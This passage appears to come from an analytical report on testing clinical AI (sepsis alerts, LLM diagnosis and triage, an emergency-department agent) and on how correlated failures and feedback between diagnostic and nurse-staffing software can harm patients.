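A monthly report on the share of sepsis cases that the model flagged wouldn't show any of this, because sensitivity stays at 80% throughout.

Each ten-point drop in specificity adds 95 alerts, but the harm may not grow at a constant rate. Nurses with time for 135 checks may manage a few more before they start delaying or skipping them, and some of the patients they reach late will be among the 40 who really have sepsis. A fragility analysis would look for the number of alerts at which this starts.

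Alerts are also less likely to be correct where the illness is rarer. The four health systems in the 2026 study had sepsis rates from 2.2% to 7.1%. With a model of 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 38% of alerts would be correct at the higher rate but only 15% at the lower one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for the same patient. When Wong, Currey and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell greatly, but the share that were correct stayed low.

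### Small changes in the input

Language models are sensitive to wording, so two notes that mean the same thing can lead to different diagnoses. A tester can check this by editing a note and comparing the answers. Some edits should not change the diagnosis, such as replacing "heart attack" with "myocardial infarction", and others should. The tester also needs to run the unedited note repeatedly as a baseline, because a language model may answer differently when it gets the same note twice. If the diagnosis changes in 4 of 100 repeat runs and in 15 of 100 runs with synonyms, about 11 of the 15 changes are due to the wording.

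*Embeddings to Diagnosis* (Vijayaraj, 2025) introduces LAPD, a framework for such tests, and applies it to five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and MedGemma 27B, which was trained for medical use. The edits masked clinical terms, negated them ("has chest pain" became "no chest pain"), replaced them with synonyms, or changed vital signs and lab results by 5–15%. Each edit affected 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the terms it could apply to. The edits produced 2,000 versions of computer-written notes and 1,800 of real hospital discharge summaries.

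Masking reduced diagnostic accuracy most, in all five models, and changing the numbers reduced it least. The study's main measure is harder to use. Vijayaraj passed the notes through a separate language model and trained a simple classifier on the result. He defines the "flip rate" as the share of edited notes that the classifier diagnoses differently from the originals. With no edits the rate should be zero, but the published value is 0.91, and it falls as the edits increase. The numbers make sense only as a rate of agreement, apparently between the classifier and the models' own diagnoses:

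| Edit, applied to every term it could affect | Agreement, computer-written notes | Agreement, real notes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 69% |
| Numbers changed | 89% | 68% |
| Synonyms | 73% | 60% |
| Negated | 71% | 42% |
| Masked | 35% | 42% |

Even on that reading, not every row shows a fault. A patient without chest pain may well have a different illness from one with it, so a changed diagnosis after negation can be correct. The synonym row is more worrying because nothing about the patient changed. The stable result for numbers could also be a fault. Lowering a potassium level of 3.6 by 14% gives 3.1, which is below the usual cut-off of 3.5, and a model that gives the same answer for both may not be using the number. Vijayaraj also suspects that the models use numbers too little. All five models are now old, and the measure can't show what happened inside them because it relies on a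 separate model.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested small changes to patient scenarios on a newer system, ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions. The study used 30 scenarios, each written once with lab results, vital signs and examination findings and once without. Each version had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the scenario included a remark meant to sway the judgement. This produced 960 answers. The tool, which ran on GPT-5 mini according to the study's log, had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

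The swaying remark mattered in borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The advice shifted in 32 of 240 answers with the remark and in 8 of 240 without it. Race and gender had no statistically significant effect. But only 35 answers in the clear urgent cases understated the urgency, too few to rule out a sizeable difference between groups.

### Missing data

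A statistical score often substitutes a typical value for a missing one, which can make an untested patient look healthy. Epic found that its second model's scores were too variable in the first hour of a visit when no complete blood count (a routine lab test) was available, and it recommends disregarding those scores.

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The 60% sensitivity at Michigan therefore applies to only about 70% of its sepsis patients, so the model flagged about 42% of the total in time. A hospital that wants to know how many patients will get a useful warning needs the 42% figure, though it may be unfair to blame the model for patients who were already septic on arrival or soon after. An analyst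 can test the effect of missing data by deleting blood counts from past records, or delaying them by an hour or two as a busy laboratory would, and counting how many warnings disappear.

An AI agent can also miss data that is in the record. Mantravadi, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026), in *ART*, found cases in which an agent reported no recent potassium result for a patient whose record contained one. They then built 600 tasks from the records of 695 patients at one institution and tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on them.

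| Correct answers, 200 tasks of each kind | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Find a result | 100% | 100% |
| Combine results over 24 hours | 28% | 64% |
| Apply a threshold and act on it | 32% | 38% |

At first the two models found the right result only 42.5% and 54.5% of the time. Both reached 100% after the researchers told them to sort the results by date, so this failure was easy to fix. The calculations were harder. If a patient's glucose readings over a day are 310, 250 and 140, the average is 233, but an agent that drops the earliest reading gets 195 and may conclude that the patient needs less insulin. Ordinary software can calculate this average without error, so an agent should probably use a calculator instead of working it out in text.

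Mantravadi and colleagues describe the results as preliminary, and both models date from 2024. The answer key may also need checking, because the paper illustrates a threshold error with potassium levels of 2.0–2.2 mg/dL, and American laboratories use that unit for magnesium.

Missing data mostly made ChatGPT Health too cautious. For patients who could safely stay at home, it gave the right advice in 66% of answers when it had the measurements and in 5% when it didn't. All of its errors sent people to a doctor unnecessarily.

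More data sometimes made the advice worse. In a scenario of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the tool sent all 16 variants of the patient to the emergency department when given only the symptoms. When also given the lab results, it told 5 of the 16 to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, and in several of these answers it called some of the results reassuring. In another scenario, the patient had suicidal thoughts and had identified a method. A crisis message appeared in all 16 conversations without measurements but in none of the 16 that included them. Testers should therefore add irrelevant normal results to a case as well as removing relevant ones.

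### Misplaced confidence

A language model generates its stated confidence the same way it generates the rest of its answer, and that confidence is not guaranteed to match how often the model is right. The standard check is to measure calibration by collecting all the answers given with, say, 90% confidence and counting how many were correct. If only 70% were, the model is overconfident by 20 points.

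Hospitals need a diagnostic system's confidence to be lower when its answer is wrong, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee. A system that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 5% of cases it gets wrong.

Chatbots can state high confidence in wrong answers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked each chatbot to rate the urgency of psychiatric cases and state its confidence. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high". The chatbots rated 23 emergencies as less urgent than they were, with high confidence every time. If a hospital had accepted the high-confidence answers and sent the rest to a doctor, the doctor would have reviewed about 73 answers and caught none of the 23 missed emergencies.

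ChatGPT Health made a related mistake by giving reassurance that the findings didn't justify. A 36-year-old with asthma had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. The patient's oxygen was slightly low and carbon dioxide was building up, which are signs that breathing may soon fail. In 28 of 32 answers, the tool didn't send the patient to the emergency department, often citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. In some of the ketoacidosis answers, it identified the illness correctly but still advised waiting a day or two.

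These two scenarios produced the study's most widely reported result, that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). The supplement also covers four other, more obvious emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the tool got all 128 of those answers right. Across all six scenarios, it underrated the emergency in 17% of answers. Two scenarios are too few to estimate the rate for emergencies in general, so the 52% is better read as a warning about illnesses that are still getting worse.

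The format of the test is also open to criticism, because the prompts told the tool to answer without asking questions and to choose a single letter. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reran the 60 cases on six leading models in four formats. The models did best when the case read like a patient's own message but they still had to choose a category. When they could answer that message freely, they did slightly worse than in the original format. So the format changes the measured failure rate, but a more natural conversation doesn't necessarily lower it. A hospital should test a system with the prompts and answer format that its staff or patients will use.

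### Losing discipline over a long shift

An agent that handles one patient well may do badly with twelve. It keeps its instructions, notes and the state of every patient in one growing text, and as the shift goes on, it may follow the early instructions less reliably. Tests on single cases can't detect this. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers on testing agents and related systems and found only 14 that were mainly about whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

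Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did examine this in *Asclepius*. They put agents in charge of a simulated emergency department with four beds, six nurses and one physician. The agents ran ten six-hour shifts, each with 12 patients who arrived throughout the shift, got worse if untreated and waited for test results. The main agent used Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and had a handwritten manual to follow.

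The agent scored 4.39 out of 5 for diagnosis but only 2.94 for critical actions, such as giving the right drugs. In one case it correctly recognised a fast, abnormal heart rhythm but gave nothing to slow it, and the patient's heart rate rose from 135 to 153. Of the patients the agent diagnosed correctly, 19% got no treatment specific to their illness.

Under its manual, the agent was supposed to treat patients before deciding where they should go next. It sent 16% of patients on with at most one treatment order in the first two hours, and 57% in the last two. Anyone who had tested it for only the first two hours would have missed most of the problem.

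Yuan and colleagues then made three changes. A second agent rewrote the manual after reviewing earlier shifts, a reference library supplied treatment details, and separate subagents handled priorities, diagnosis and treatment. With all three, the share of patients sent on too soon rose only from 10% to 12% during the shift. Both versions received the same patients in the same order, so harder cases late in the shift can't have caused the first agent's decline. The score for critical actions rose by 0.73 points overall, and by 0.63 on the four shifts the second agent hadn't seen when it rewrote the manual.

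The improved agent also gave severely ill patients more timely care. Their average timeliness score had been 1.13 points below other patients', and the gap shrank to 0.23. Some of that gain may be the result of how the patients were chosen, because the "severe" group was the 20 patients whose treatment was rated lowest overall in the original run. Patients picked for a bad first result tend to do better the second time even if nothing has changed.

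The study has other limits. Language models graded the agents and generated the patients' vital signs. Each version ran only once per shift, so it is unclear how much the results would vary if an agent repeated a shift. The simulation never changed the number of nurses, so it didn't test how the agent would handle absences. A hospital testing its own agent should repeat each shift several times and place the same patient early in some runs and late in others. Any difference in that patient's care would then come from the timing and the workload, not from the illness.

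### A trial in which AI helped

The strongest evidence for diagnostic AI comes from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned women either to this routine or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

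Lång and colleagues published the first results, covering about 80,000 women, in *The Lancet Oncology* in 2023. Screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

The number of women diagnosed with cancer between one screening and the next is a better measure of screening AI than the number of cancers it finds. Many cancers diagnosed between screenings are ones that screening missed, while some found at screening would never have caused harm. In a trial of more than 100,000 women, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, the rate of diagnosis between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI support was no worse, and it did.

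The way the trial used the AI probably mattered as much as the software's accuracy. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so when the software underrated a cancer, the woman lost only the second reading. The software also saved work on the large majority of women who were healthy, whereas a sepsis model creates work every time it wrongly flags a patient. Mammograms are also more uniform than ward records, which depend on who charted what and when. But the trial used one AI product and one type of mammography machine, so a screening programme with different equipment would need to check the risk scores on its own images before giving up the second reader.

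## Failures that hit many wards or patients at once

A radiologist who checks screening software is most useful when the two tend to miss different cancers. Similarly, a hospital can cope with ten wards that sometimes run short of nurses if they run short on different nights.

### Two readers and ten wards

Suppose each of two readers misses 10% of cases. If their misses are independent, both miss the same case 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). In general, the chance that both miss is

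p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each reader's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. The second term is the covariance of two yes-or-no errors. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) uses the same term to show how correlation weakens a majority vote. With ρ = 0.5, both readers miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% of cases. The second reader then catches only 45% of the first reader's misses, compared with 90% if the two are independent.

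A hospital can estimate ρ by running past cases with known diagnoses through both readers. If each reader misses 20 of 200 cases and both miss the same 11, the double-miss rate is 5.5% and ρ is 0.5. That value is plausible for two language models, since *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) measured correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between pairs of five models on 500 calculation problems. Correlations in that range would put the double-miss rate between 4.4% and 6.9%. Those problems weren't medical, and the correlation between a radiologist and software could be quite different.

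A second copy of the same model is a poor check on the first copy's diagnoses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites experiments in which agents built on the same model failed together so often that multiplying their separate failure rates did not give a valid estimate of how often both would fail. A vendor who claims a 1% miss rate for an agent that checks its own diagnoses has probably multiplied the rates this way.

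Two hypothetical hospitals each have ten wards, and each ward fails, meaning it is understaffed, on 5% of shifts. In the first hospital, the wards fail independently. In the second, a shared cause makes all ten wards fail together on 1% of shifts, which accounts for a fifth of each ward's failures. On the remaining shifts, each ward fails independently about 4% of the time, so its overall rate is still 5%.

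| | Independent failures | A fifth share one cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wards failing per shift | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shifts on which no ward fails | 60% | 66% |
| Shifts on which five or more fail together | 6 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Wards left without help per 1,000 shifts, if the hospital can rescue three at a time | 1 | 70 |

With two 12-hour shifts a day, five or more of the ten wards would fail in the same shift about once in 20 years if their failures were independent. With the shared cause, all ten would fail together about seven times a year. A monthly average wouldn't show the difference, and the hospital with the shared cause would have more shifts without any failures, because its failures are concentrated in fewer shifts.

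The last row shows why failures harm patients more when they happen together. Three spare nurses, each able to rescue one ward, are enough on almost every shift when failures are independent, but if all ten wards fail at once, seven get no help.

Staffing records can reveal a shared cause. If wards failed independently, the expected number of shifts with five or more failing together would be about 0.09 over two years (1,460 shifts), so even two such shifts are strong evidence against independence. Flu, snow and school holidays also keep nurses away from many wards at once, so an analyst should rule them out before treating those shifts as evidence against the software.

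### Listing what the systems share

An analyst can look for shared causes before a failure by making a grid. Each row is one system on one ward, such as the sepsis alert on the surgical ward or the acuity score on the heart ward. Each column is something the systems depend on. Each entry has to name the product, version and supplier, because a vague entry like "cloud" could appear in every row even if the systems used different services. Any entry that appears in two or more rows is a possible shared cause.

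| Shared item | How a fault would appear on several wards |
|---|---|
| Model | Every ward's alert misses the same kind of patient. The misses are weeks apart, so nobody connects them. |
| Vendor's update | Scores on many wards jump within the same hour, in the same direction, though the patients haven't changed. |
| Record system | Lab results or charting arrive late everywhere. Patients look both healthier and less demanding than they are. |
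| Cloud service | Screens go blank on every ward that uses the service or, worse, keep showing old values. |
| Training data | Products from different vendors underrate the same patients, because few such patients were in the data. |
| Scoring rule | Every ward with a certain kind of patient asks for too few nurses. |

Suppose a medical ward and a surgical ward use sepsis alerts from different vendors, but both alerts get their lab results through the same connection to the record system. A two-hour delay in that connection will weaken both alerts. The model column doesn't show this shared risk, because it has a different entry for each ward.

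The training-data column is the hardest to fill in. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) notes that healthcare algorithms draw disproportionately on data from a handful of large hospitals in California, Massachusetts and New York, so two vendors may have trained on much the same patients without knowing it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) warns that developers disclose so little about how they build their systems that outsiders can rarely identify shared components, but it adds that measuring shared outcomes requires only the systems' outputs. Even without the training-data information, a hospital can therefore run both products on the same past cases and count the cases that both get wrong.

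Backup arrangements belong on the grid too. If five wards each plan to borrow the same spare nurse, only one of them has a backup when all five run short. This can also happen between hospitals. If several hospitals use AI agents to fill roster gaps, the agents might all message the same agency nurses during a flu outbreak. This example is hypothetical, but Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, that some failures arise between agents and that no single organisation's controls can address them. A hospital can at least ask the agency how many other hospitals are counting on the same nurses.

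### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, software that protects Windows computers from cyberattacks. Computers that installed the update crashed. Falcon has no clinical function, so a grid that covered only clinical software would have left it out.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks on either side. Of 2,232 hospitals with data, 759 (34%) had a disruption. The connections that hospitals provide for other software to read patient records failed an average of 6 times a day before the outage and 128 times on the day itself.

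Of the 1,098 services that failed, the researchers classed 239 as directly relevant to patient care, including systems for viewing scans, monitoring unborn babies and looking up patient records. They classed another 169 as operational, including staff scheduling and workforce management. Imaging and scheduling systems can fail on the same morning even if they exchange no data. The study groups the services by type and not by hospital, so it is unclear how many hospitals lost both.

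About 58% of the disruptions for which the study gives a duration ended within six hours, and about 8% lasted more than two days. The study covered hospitals that use Epic's record system, and its method has trouble detecting services that run in the cloud or behind a firewall, so the 34% figure isn't an estimate for all American hospitals. The researchers inferred each disruption from a lack of response, without confirmation from the hospital, and didn't measure harm to patients.

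*Resilience in the Face of Disruption* (Dennis, Evans and colleagues, 2025) is an account from inside ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. It reports 8,647 crashes, equal to about 60% of the group's devices. A restart fixed most of them, but staff had to repair 729 by hand. CrowdStrike replaced the faulty file after 78 minutes, three minutes before ECU Health's staff first reported a crash. A faster response by ECU Health could therefore have shortened the repairs but not prevented the crashes.

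ECU Health's record system stayed up, which Dennis and colleagues attribute to the timing of the faulty update. It arrived just after midnight, when few people were using the system, so many of its servers weren't in use and didn't crash. The same update at ten in the morning might have brought the record system down. ECU Health had also recently given its clinical staff mobile phones. Many of these kept working because the fault didn't affect them, so nurses could record medications even when the computer next to them had crashed.

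### When every screen is wrong in the same way

A wrong answer repeated across many wards or patients is harder to notice than an outage, because all the screens keep working. In an outage, staff can see that the system is down and switch to their downtime procedure.

Suppose the acuity software scores every patient 20% too low, perhaps because an update removed a category of care that everyone needs. Each score aₚ becomes 0.8aₚ, so every nurse's displayed workload also falls by 20%, and the same assignment still minimizes the heaviest workload. In the earlier example with six patients and two nurses, the even split of 6 and 6 becomes 4.8 and 4.8. A charge nurse who checks whether the assignment is fair will correctly conclude that it is.

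A workload score that is too low leaves a ward short of nurses. Suppose the patients on a ward need 120 hours of nursing in a 12-hour shift, which takes ten nurses. If the software underestimates this by 20%, it calculates 96 hours and requests eight nurses. Each nurse then has 15 hours of work to do in 12 hours, a 25% overload. If ten such wards use the same score, the hospital is 20 nurses short, and no ward stands out from the others.

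When only one patient's score is wrong, a colleague can help the nurse who falls behind. Here every nurse is behind, so nobody is free. Safety limits weaken as well, since a rule that no nurse may have more than 6 points now allows 7.5 points of real work. (One part of the assignment can change. With a fixed continuity penalty, lower scores make moves look less worthwhile, so the software will make slightly fewer of them.)

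If an update introduces the error, the hours requested will drop overnight while the number of patients stays the same. If the error has been there since the software was installed, there will be no drop, so the hospital needs a measure that doesn't come from the score, such as overtime or a nurse's own estimate of the hours a sample of patients need.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

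Diagnostic AI tools from different vendors could give the same wrong answer. For statistical scores such as Epic's sepsis model, the risk of shared errors depends mainly on who uses the same product. The risk is harder to judge for language models, because different companies may train theirs on much the same text.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of model errors, covering more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 general-knowledge questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models, so better models won't necessarily solve the problem of shared errors. A Google model and a Writer model agreed on 99.9% of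 the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Medical questions show a similar pattern. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models from six providers, and all twelve missed 107. The weakest model missed about 35% of the questions. Even if all twelve had been that weak, the expected number of questions missed by all of them would be 0.01 if their errors were independent. At least eight models chose the same wrong answer on 94 of the 107.

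Some of that agreement may be due to flaws in the test. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer key, and it marked the key as wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions. No clinician checked the audit. The remaining 42 questions are still far more than chance would produce, though partly because some questions are hard for everyone. In an older test, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same wrong answer to seven questions, and the key or the answer options were at fault in six of those. But the models shared 160 misses in total, and the key was sound for most of them. If nearly every model gives the same answer and it differs from the key, a tester should check the key first.

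The clearest evidence about potential harm comes from radiology. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 200 written questions for which a radiologist had marked the answers that could seriously harm a patient. They also formed four groups of three models, and each group answered by majority vote. Without reference material, all three models in a group chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average. The 34 models in the study were wrong 26.5% of the time on average. Three models with that error rate whose errors were independent would all be wrong on only 1.9% of questions, and would choose the same wrong answer even less often.

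Using models from different makers gave only limited protection. A group of three of Alibaba's Qwen models shared a wrong answer on 7.5% of questions, compared with 7.0% for a group of large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek. When Wind and colleagues gave every model the same passages from a radiology reference site, the mixed group's accuracy rose slightly, from 85.5% to 87.0%, but its shared wrong answers also rose, to 9.0%. That increase in shared wrong answers amounts to only four questions, and the Qwen group's rate fell with the same passages. Still, a common reference library is another shared dependency and belongs on the grid.

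Research outside medicine also suggests that using models from different makers may not prevent shared errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Google model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Adding a second model helped most when its errors differed most from the first model's, regardless of who made it.

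Voting among several models therefore gains little. On the medical questions, all twelve models voting together got 88.0% right, and the best single model got 88.3%. The best possible group of four, chosen after the results were known, reached 89.4% at about three times the cost. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually agreed with each other, so they often won the vote.

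All of these tests were multiple choice, which probably exaggerates the agreement because there are only a few wrong answers to choose from. A hospital should therefore measure agreement on its own cases, with diagnoses in free text. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) provides a suitable measure, which is the number of cases where both models give the same wrong answer divided by the number where at least one is wrong. In the example of two readers and 200 cases, at least one reader is wrong in 29 (20 + 20 − 11). If they give the same wrong diagnosis in 8 of those, the result is 8/29, or 28%. The hospital should report this figure as well as ρ, because two identical wrong diagnoses look like confirmation, whereas two different ones would at least prompt a doctor to look again.

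### Is it better to use one system everywhere?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate for each decision-maker separately. The harm can occur without an outage or other shock.

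Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics overstate the danger. Their paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), is mainly about hiring. They argue that if every firm uses the same algorithm, no more people end up without work, because the number of jobs is the same and each one still goes to someone.

This argument doesn't apply to diagnosis. A hospital has no fixed number of sepsis diagnoses to give out, so when every ward's alert misses the same kind of patient, no other patient benefits. For staffing, whether the argument holds depends on how the hospital uses the score. If the hospital has 80 nurses on duty and uses the score only to divide them among ten wards, scoring every patient 20% too low changes nothing. If the score also determines how many nurses to call in, every ward gets fewer nurses.

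Hedden and Raghavan also argue in favour of monoculture that a fault is easier to find and remove when every decision comes from one algorithm, and this applies well to hospitals. If a scoring error affects one patient in 500, a case may take most of a year to appear on a ward that sees 50 patients a month, but about one a month will appear across ten such wards with the same software. Once someone finds the fault, one correction fixes all ten. Nurses who move between wards also have only one score to learn, and managers can compare wards directly. A shared score such as Sentara's probably also gets more testing than each ward's own home-made score would.

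A shared system can have fewer failures overall and still be more dangerous. Suppose ten wards with separate software each fail independently on 8% of shifts. One well-tested shared system would cut this to 4%, but a fifth of the remaining ward failures would happen on shifts when all ten wards fail at once. Over 1,000 shifts, ward failures would fall from 800 to 400. But if the hospital can help only three wards at a time, the number left without help would rise from about 6 to about 56. That hospital should first try to make the shared failures rarer, while one that could help all ten wards at once should choose the shared system.

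A hospital can often limit how many wards a fault reaches without giving up the common system. If the vendor allows it, the hospital can install each update on one ward a few days before the rest, so that a faulty update hits one ward instead of ten. This wouldn't catch a scoring rule that has been wrong since the beginning. And when an update fixes a dangerous fault, the delay leaves nine wards with that fault for a few more days.

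## How one error spreads between diagnosis and staffing

A hospital that installs an update on one ward first protects the other nine from a shared fault. This doesn't help with an error that starts with one patient and passes from the diagnostic software to the staffing software and back. Such an error can start when the diagnostic software misses an illness or raises a false alarm.

### From a missed illness to a late observation

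For example, a man recovering from bowel surgery may develop an infection one evening. If the early-warning score doesn't flag him, no doctor orders blood tests or hourly observations, and his acuity score stays low. Because of that low score, the ward gets fewer nurses for the night, or his nurse gets an extra patient. She is busier, so she takes his observations late or skips a set. Without a new pulse or blood pressure reading, his early-warning score also stays low, and the cycle repeats.

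In the table below, a documented link is one observed in a study or at a hospital. A plausible link follows from how the software works, but nobody has measured how often it happens. An untested link is based only on reasoning.

| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses the illness | Documented | Epic's first sepsis model missed two-thirds of cases at Michigan |
| The acuity score stays low | Plausible | Epic's acuity score counts orders and charting, and a missed illness produces few of either |
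| The ward gets fewer nurses, or his nurse gets more patients | Plausible | Hospitals do use acuity scores for these decisions, but the effect of one wrong score depends on the ward |
| Observations are late or skipped | Documented | Research links low staffing to omitted care |
| The early-warning score stays low | Plausible | A score can't reflect a blood pressure that nobody has taken |
| The whole chain repeats | Untested | Each study covers one link, and none follows a patient all the way round |

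One missed patient has a limited effect on the staffing level. Suppose the infection adds 3 hours of nursing to a 12-hour shift, and the ward rounds its need up to whole nurses. If the true need is 121 hours, the ward should get 11 nurses. The software calculates 118 hours and requests 10. A 3-hour error leaves the ward one nurse short on about one shift in four. Even then, the ward lacks at most 3 hours of nursing, because the extra nurse would have had time to spare.

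The effect on nurse assignment is more serious, because all 3 hours fall on one nurse. The effect on the staffing level becomes more serious when the software misses the same illness in several patients. Four such patients would leave the ward a full nurse short.

An error is less likely to spread from diagnosis to staffing where nurses score the patients themselves. Almost all of England's acute hospital trusts use the Safer Nursing Care Tool, which sorts patients into five categories by how ill and how dependent on nursing they are. A nurse who sees that the man is pale and confused can put him in a higher category, whatever the early-warning score shows. But assessing a 30-bed ward three times a day could take a senior nurse up to 30 minutes, plus time for data entry, according to unpublished observations that Saville, Griffiths and colleagues (2025) cite from their own work in *Predicting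 Nurse Staffing Requirements From Routinely Collected Data (PREDICT-NURSE) protocol*.

Their project aims to calculate the need for nurses from data that hospitals already collect. This would save nurses time and could detect changes between assessments, but it could also remove a nurse's independent assessment of the patient. The researchers plan to check their algorithms against patient outcomes and nurses' own views of whether staffing was adequate. An algorithm could pass both checks on average and still underestimate how much care a patient needs when nobody has recorded the patient's illness.

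### What understaffing does to patients

Saville's group at the University of Southampton also conducted an observational study of more than 130,000 patients at one English hospital. The hazard of death (the risk of dying at any given moment) was 9% higher for patients who experienced staffing below the level that the Safer Nursing Care Tool recommended. If 40 of every 1,000 patients would have died anyway, a 9% increase means three or four more deaths. The group cites other studies that also found more deaths when staffing fell below the level a tool had calculated.

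An observational study can't prove that the missing nurses caused the deaths, because shifts that are short of nurses may differ in other ways. For example, a flu outbreak may both keep nurses at home and make patients sicker. Comparing staffing with patients' needs, rather than just counting nurses, reduces this problem. Results from one hospital also may not apply to others.

A study like this can also miss the first chain. If the tool underestimates how much care a ward's patients need, it recommends too few nurses, and the study counts an understaffed shift as fully staffed. Mixing understaffed shifts with adequately staffed ones would usually make understaffing look less harmful than it is. The researchers did find that nurses tended to judge staffing inadequate when it fell below the tool's recommendation, so the tool's errors can't be large everywhere.

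Late observations may not have caused the deaths, since a short-staffed ward may also give antibiotics late. Saville and colleagues list delayed discharge, adverse events and omitted care among the harms that research has linked to low staffing. Omitted care is a broad category, and the chain depends only on late observations. A hospital can use the times in its own records to calculate the share of observations that were late at each staffing level. It should compare staffing levels within the same ward, at the same hour of day, and among patients on the same observation schedule, since a patient due hourly observations has more chances to get a late one than a patient due them every four hours.

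Understaffing can also cause more understaffing over several months. Saville and colleagues describe prolonged understaffing as a risk factor for burnout, resignations and sickness absence. A ward that is often short of nurses in March may therefore have fewer to roster in June, even if its software works perfectly by then.

### From false alerts to lost nursing time

The second chain starts with an alert for a patient who isn't ill. In the earlier sepsis example, a ten-point drop in specificity gave nurses about 16 extra hours of checking per 1,000 patients. False alerts are well documented, but that figure assumed each alert takes 10 minutes to check, so a hospital would need to time the checks on its own wards.

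The time nurses lose to alerts plausibly comes from other patients, whose observations and charting are then late. The staffing studies support this only if an hour lost to alerts does the same harm as an hour lost to absence. UCLA Health has documented that late charting makes the acuity score differ from the nurse's own view. If the score is too low when the hospital plans the next shift, that shift could plausibly get too few nurses. This sequence as a whole is untested.

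A false alert can also raise a healthy patient's acuity score if a doctor responds by ordering tests and observations, which add to the nurse's actual workload. If the hospital can call in more nurses when scores rise, their hours help cover the added work, and the error affects other patients less. If the number of nurses is fixed, the time comes from other patients' care. The same alert system could therefore be tolerable in one hospital and harmful in another with less flexible staffing.

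### How much an error can grow

A simple formula shows how feedback increases an error. Let unmet need be the nursing hours that patients need but don't get. Suppose the first error causes one hour of unmet need, and each hour of unmet need leads to a further g hours in the next round. The total is

T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), as long as g is less than 1.

The terms after the first hour add up to the whole series multiplied by g, so T = 1 + gT, which gives T = 1/(1 − g). If g is 1 or more, each round is at least as large as the one before, and the total grows until something outside the formula stops it.

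| g | Total after three rounds of feedback | Final total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 3.4 | 10 |

Feedback eventually doubles the first error when g = 0.5 and multiplies it by five when g = 0.8. But strong feedback needs many rounds to reach its full effect. If each round takes four hours, a 12-hour shift has time for three, so at g = 0.8 the error is about three times its original size when the shift ends. It keeps growing towards five times only if the next shift starts with the same wrong scores.

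The formula is very sensitive when g is close to 1. If an analyst estimates g as 0.8, the formula gives a total of 5, but if that estimate could be off by 0.1 either way, the total could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10. Reporting only the 5 would be misleading.

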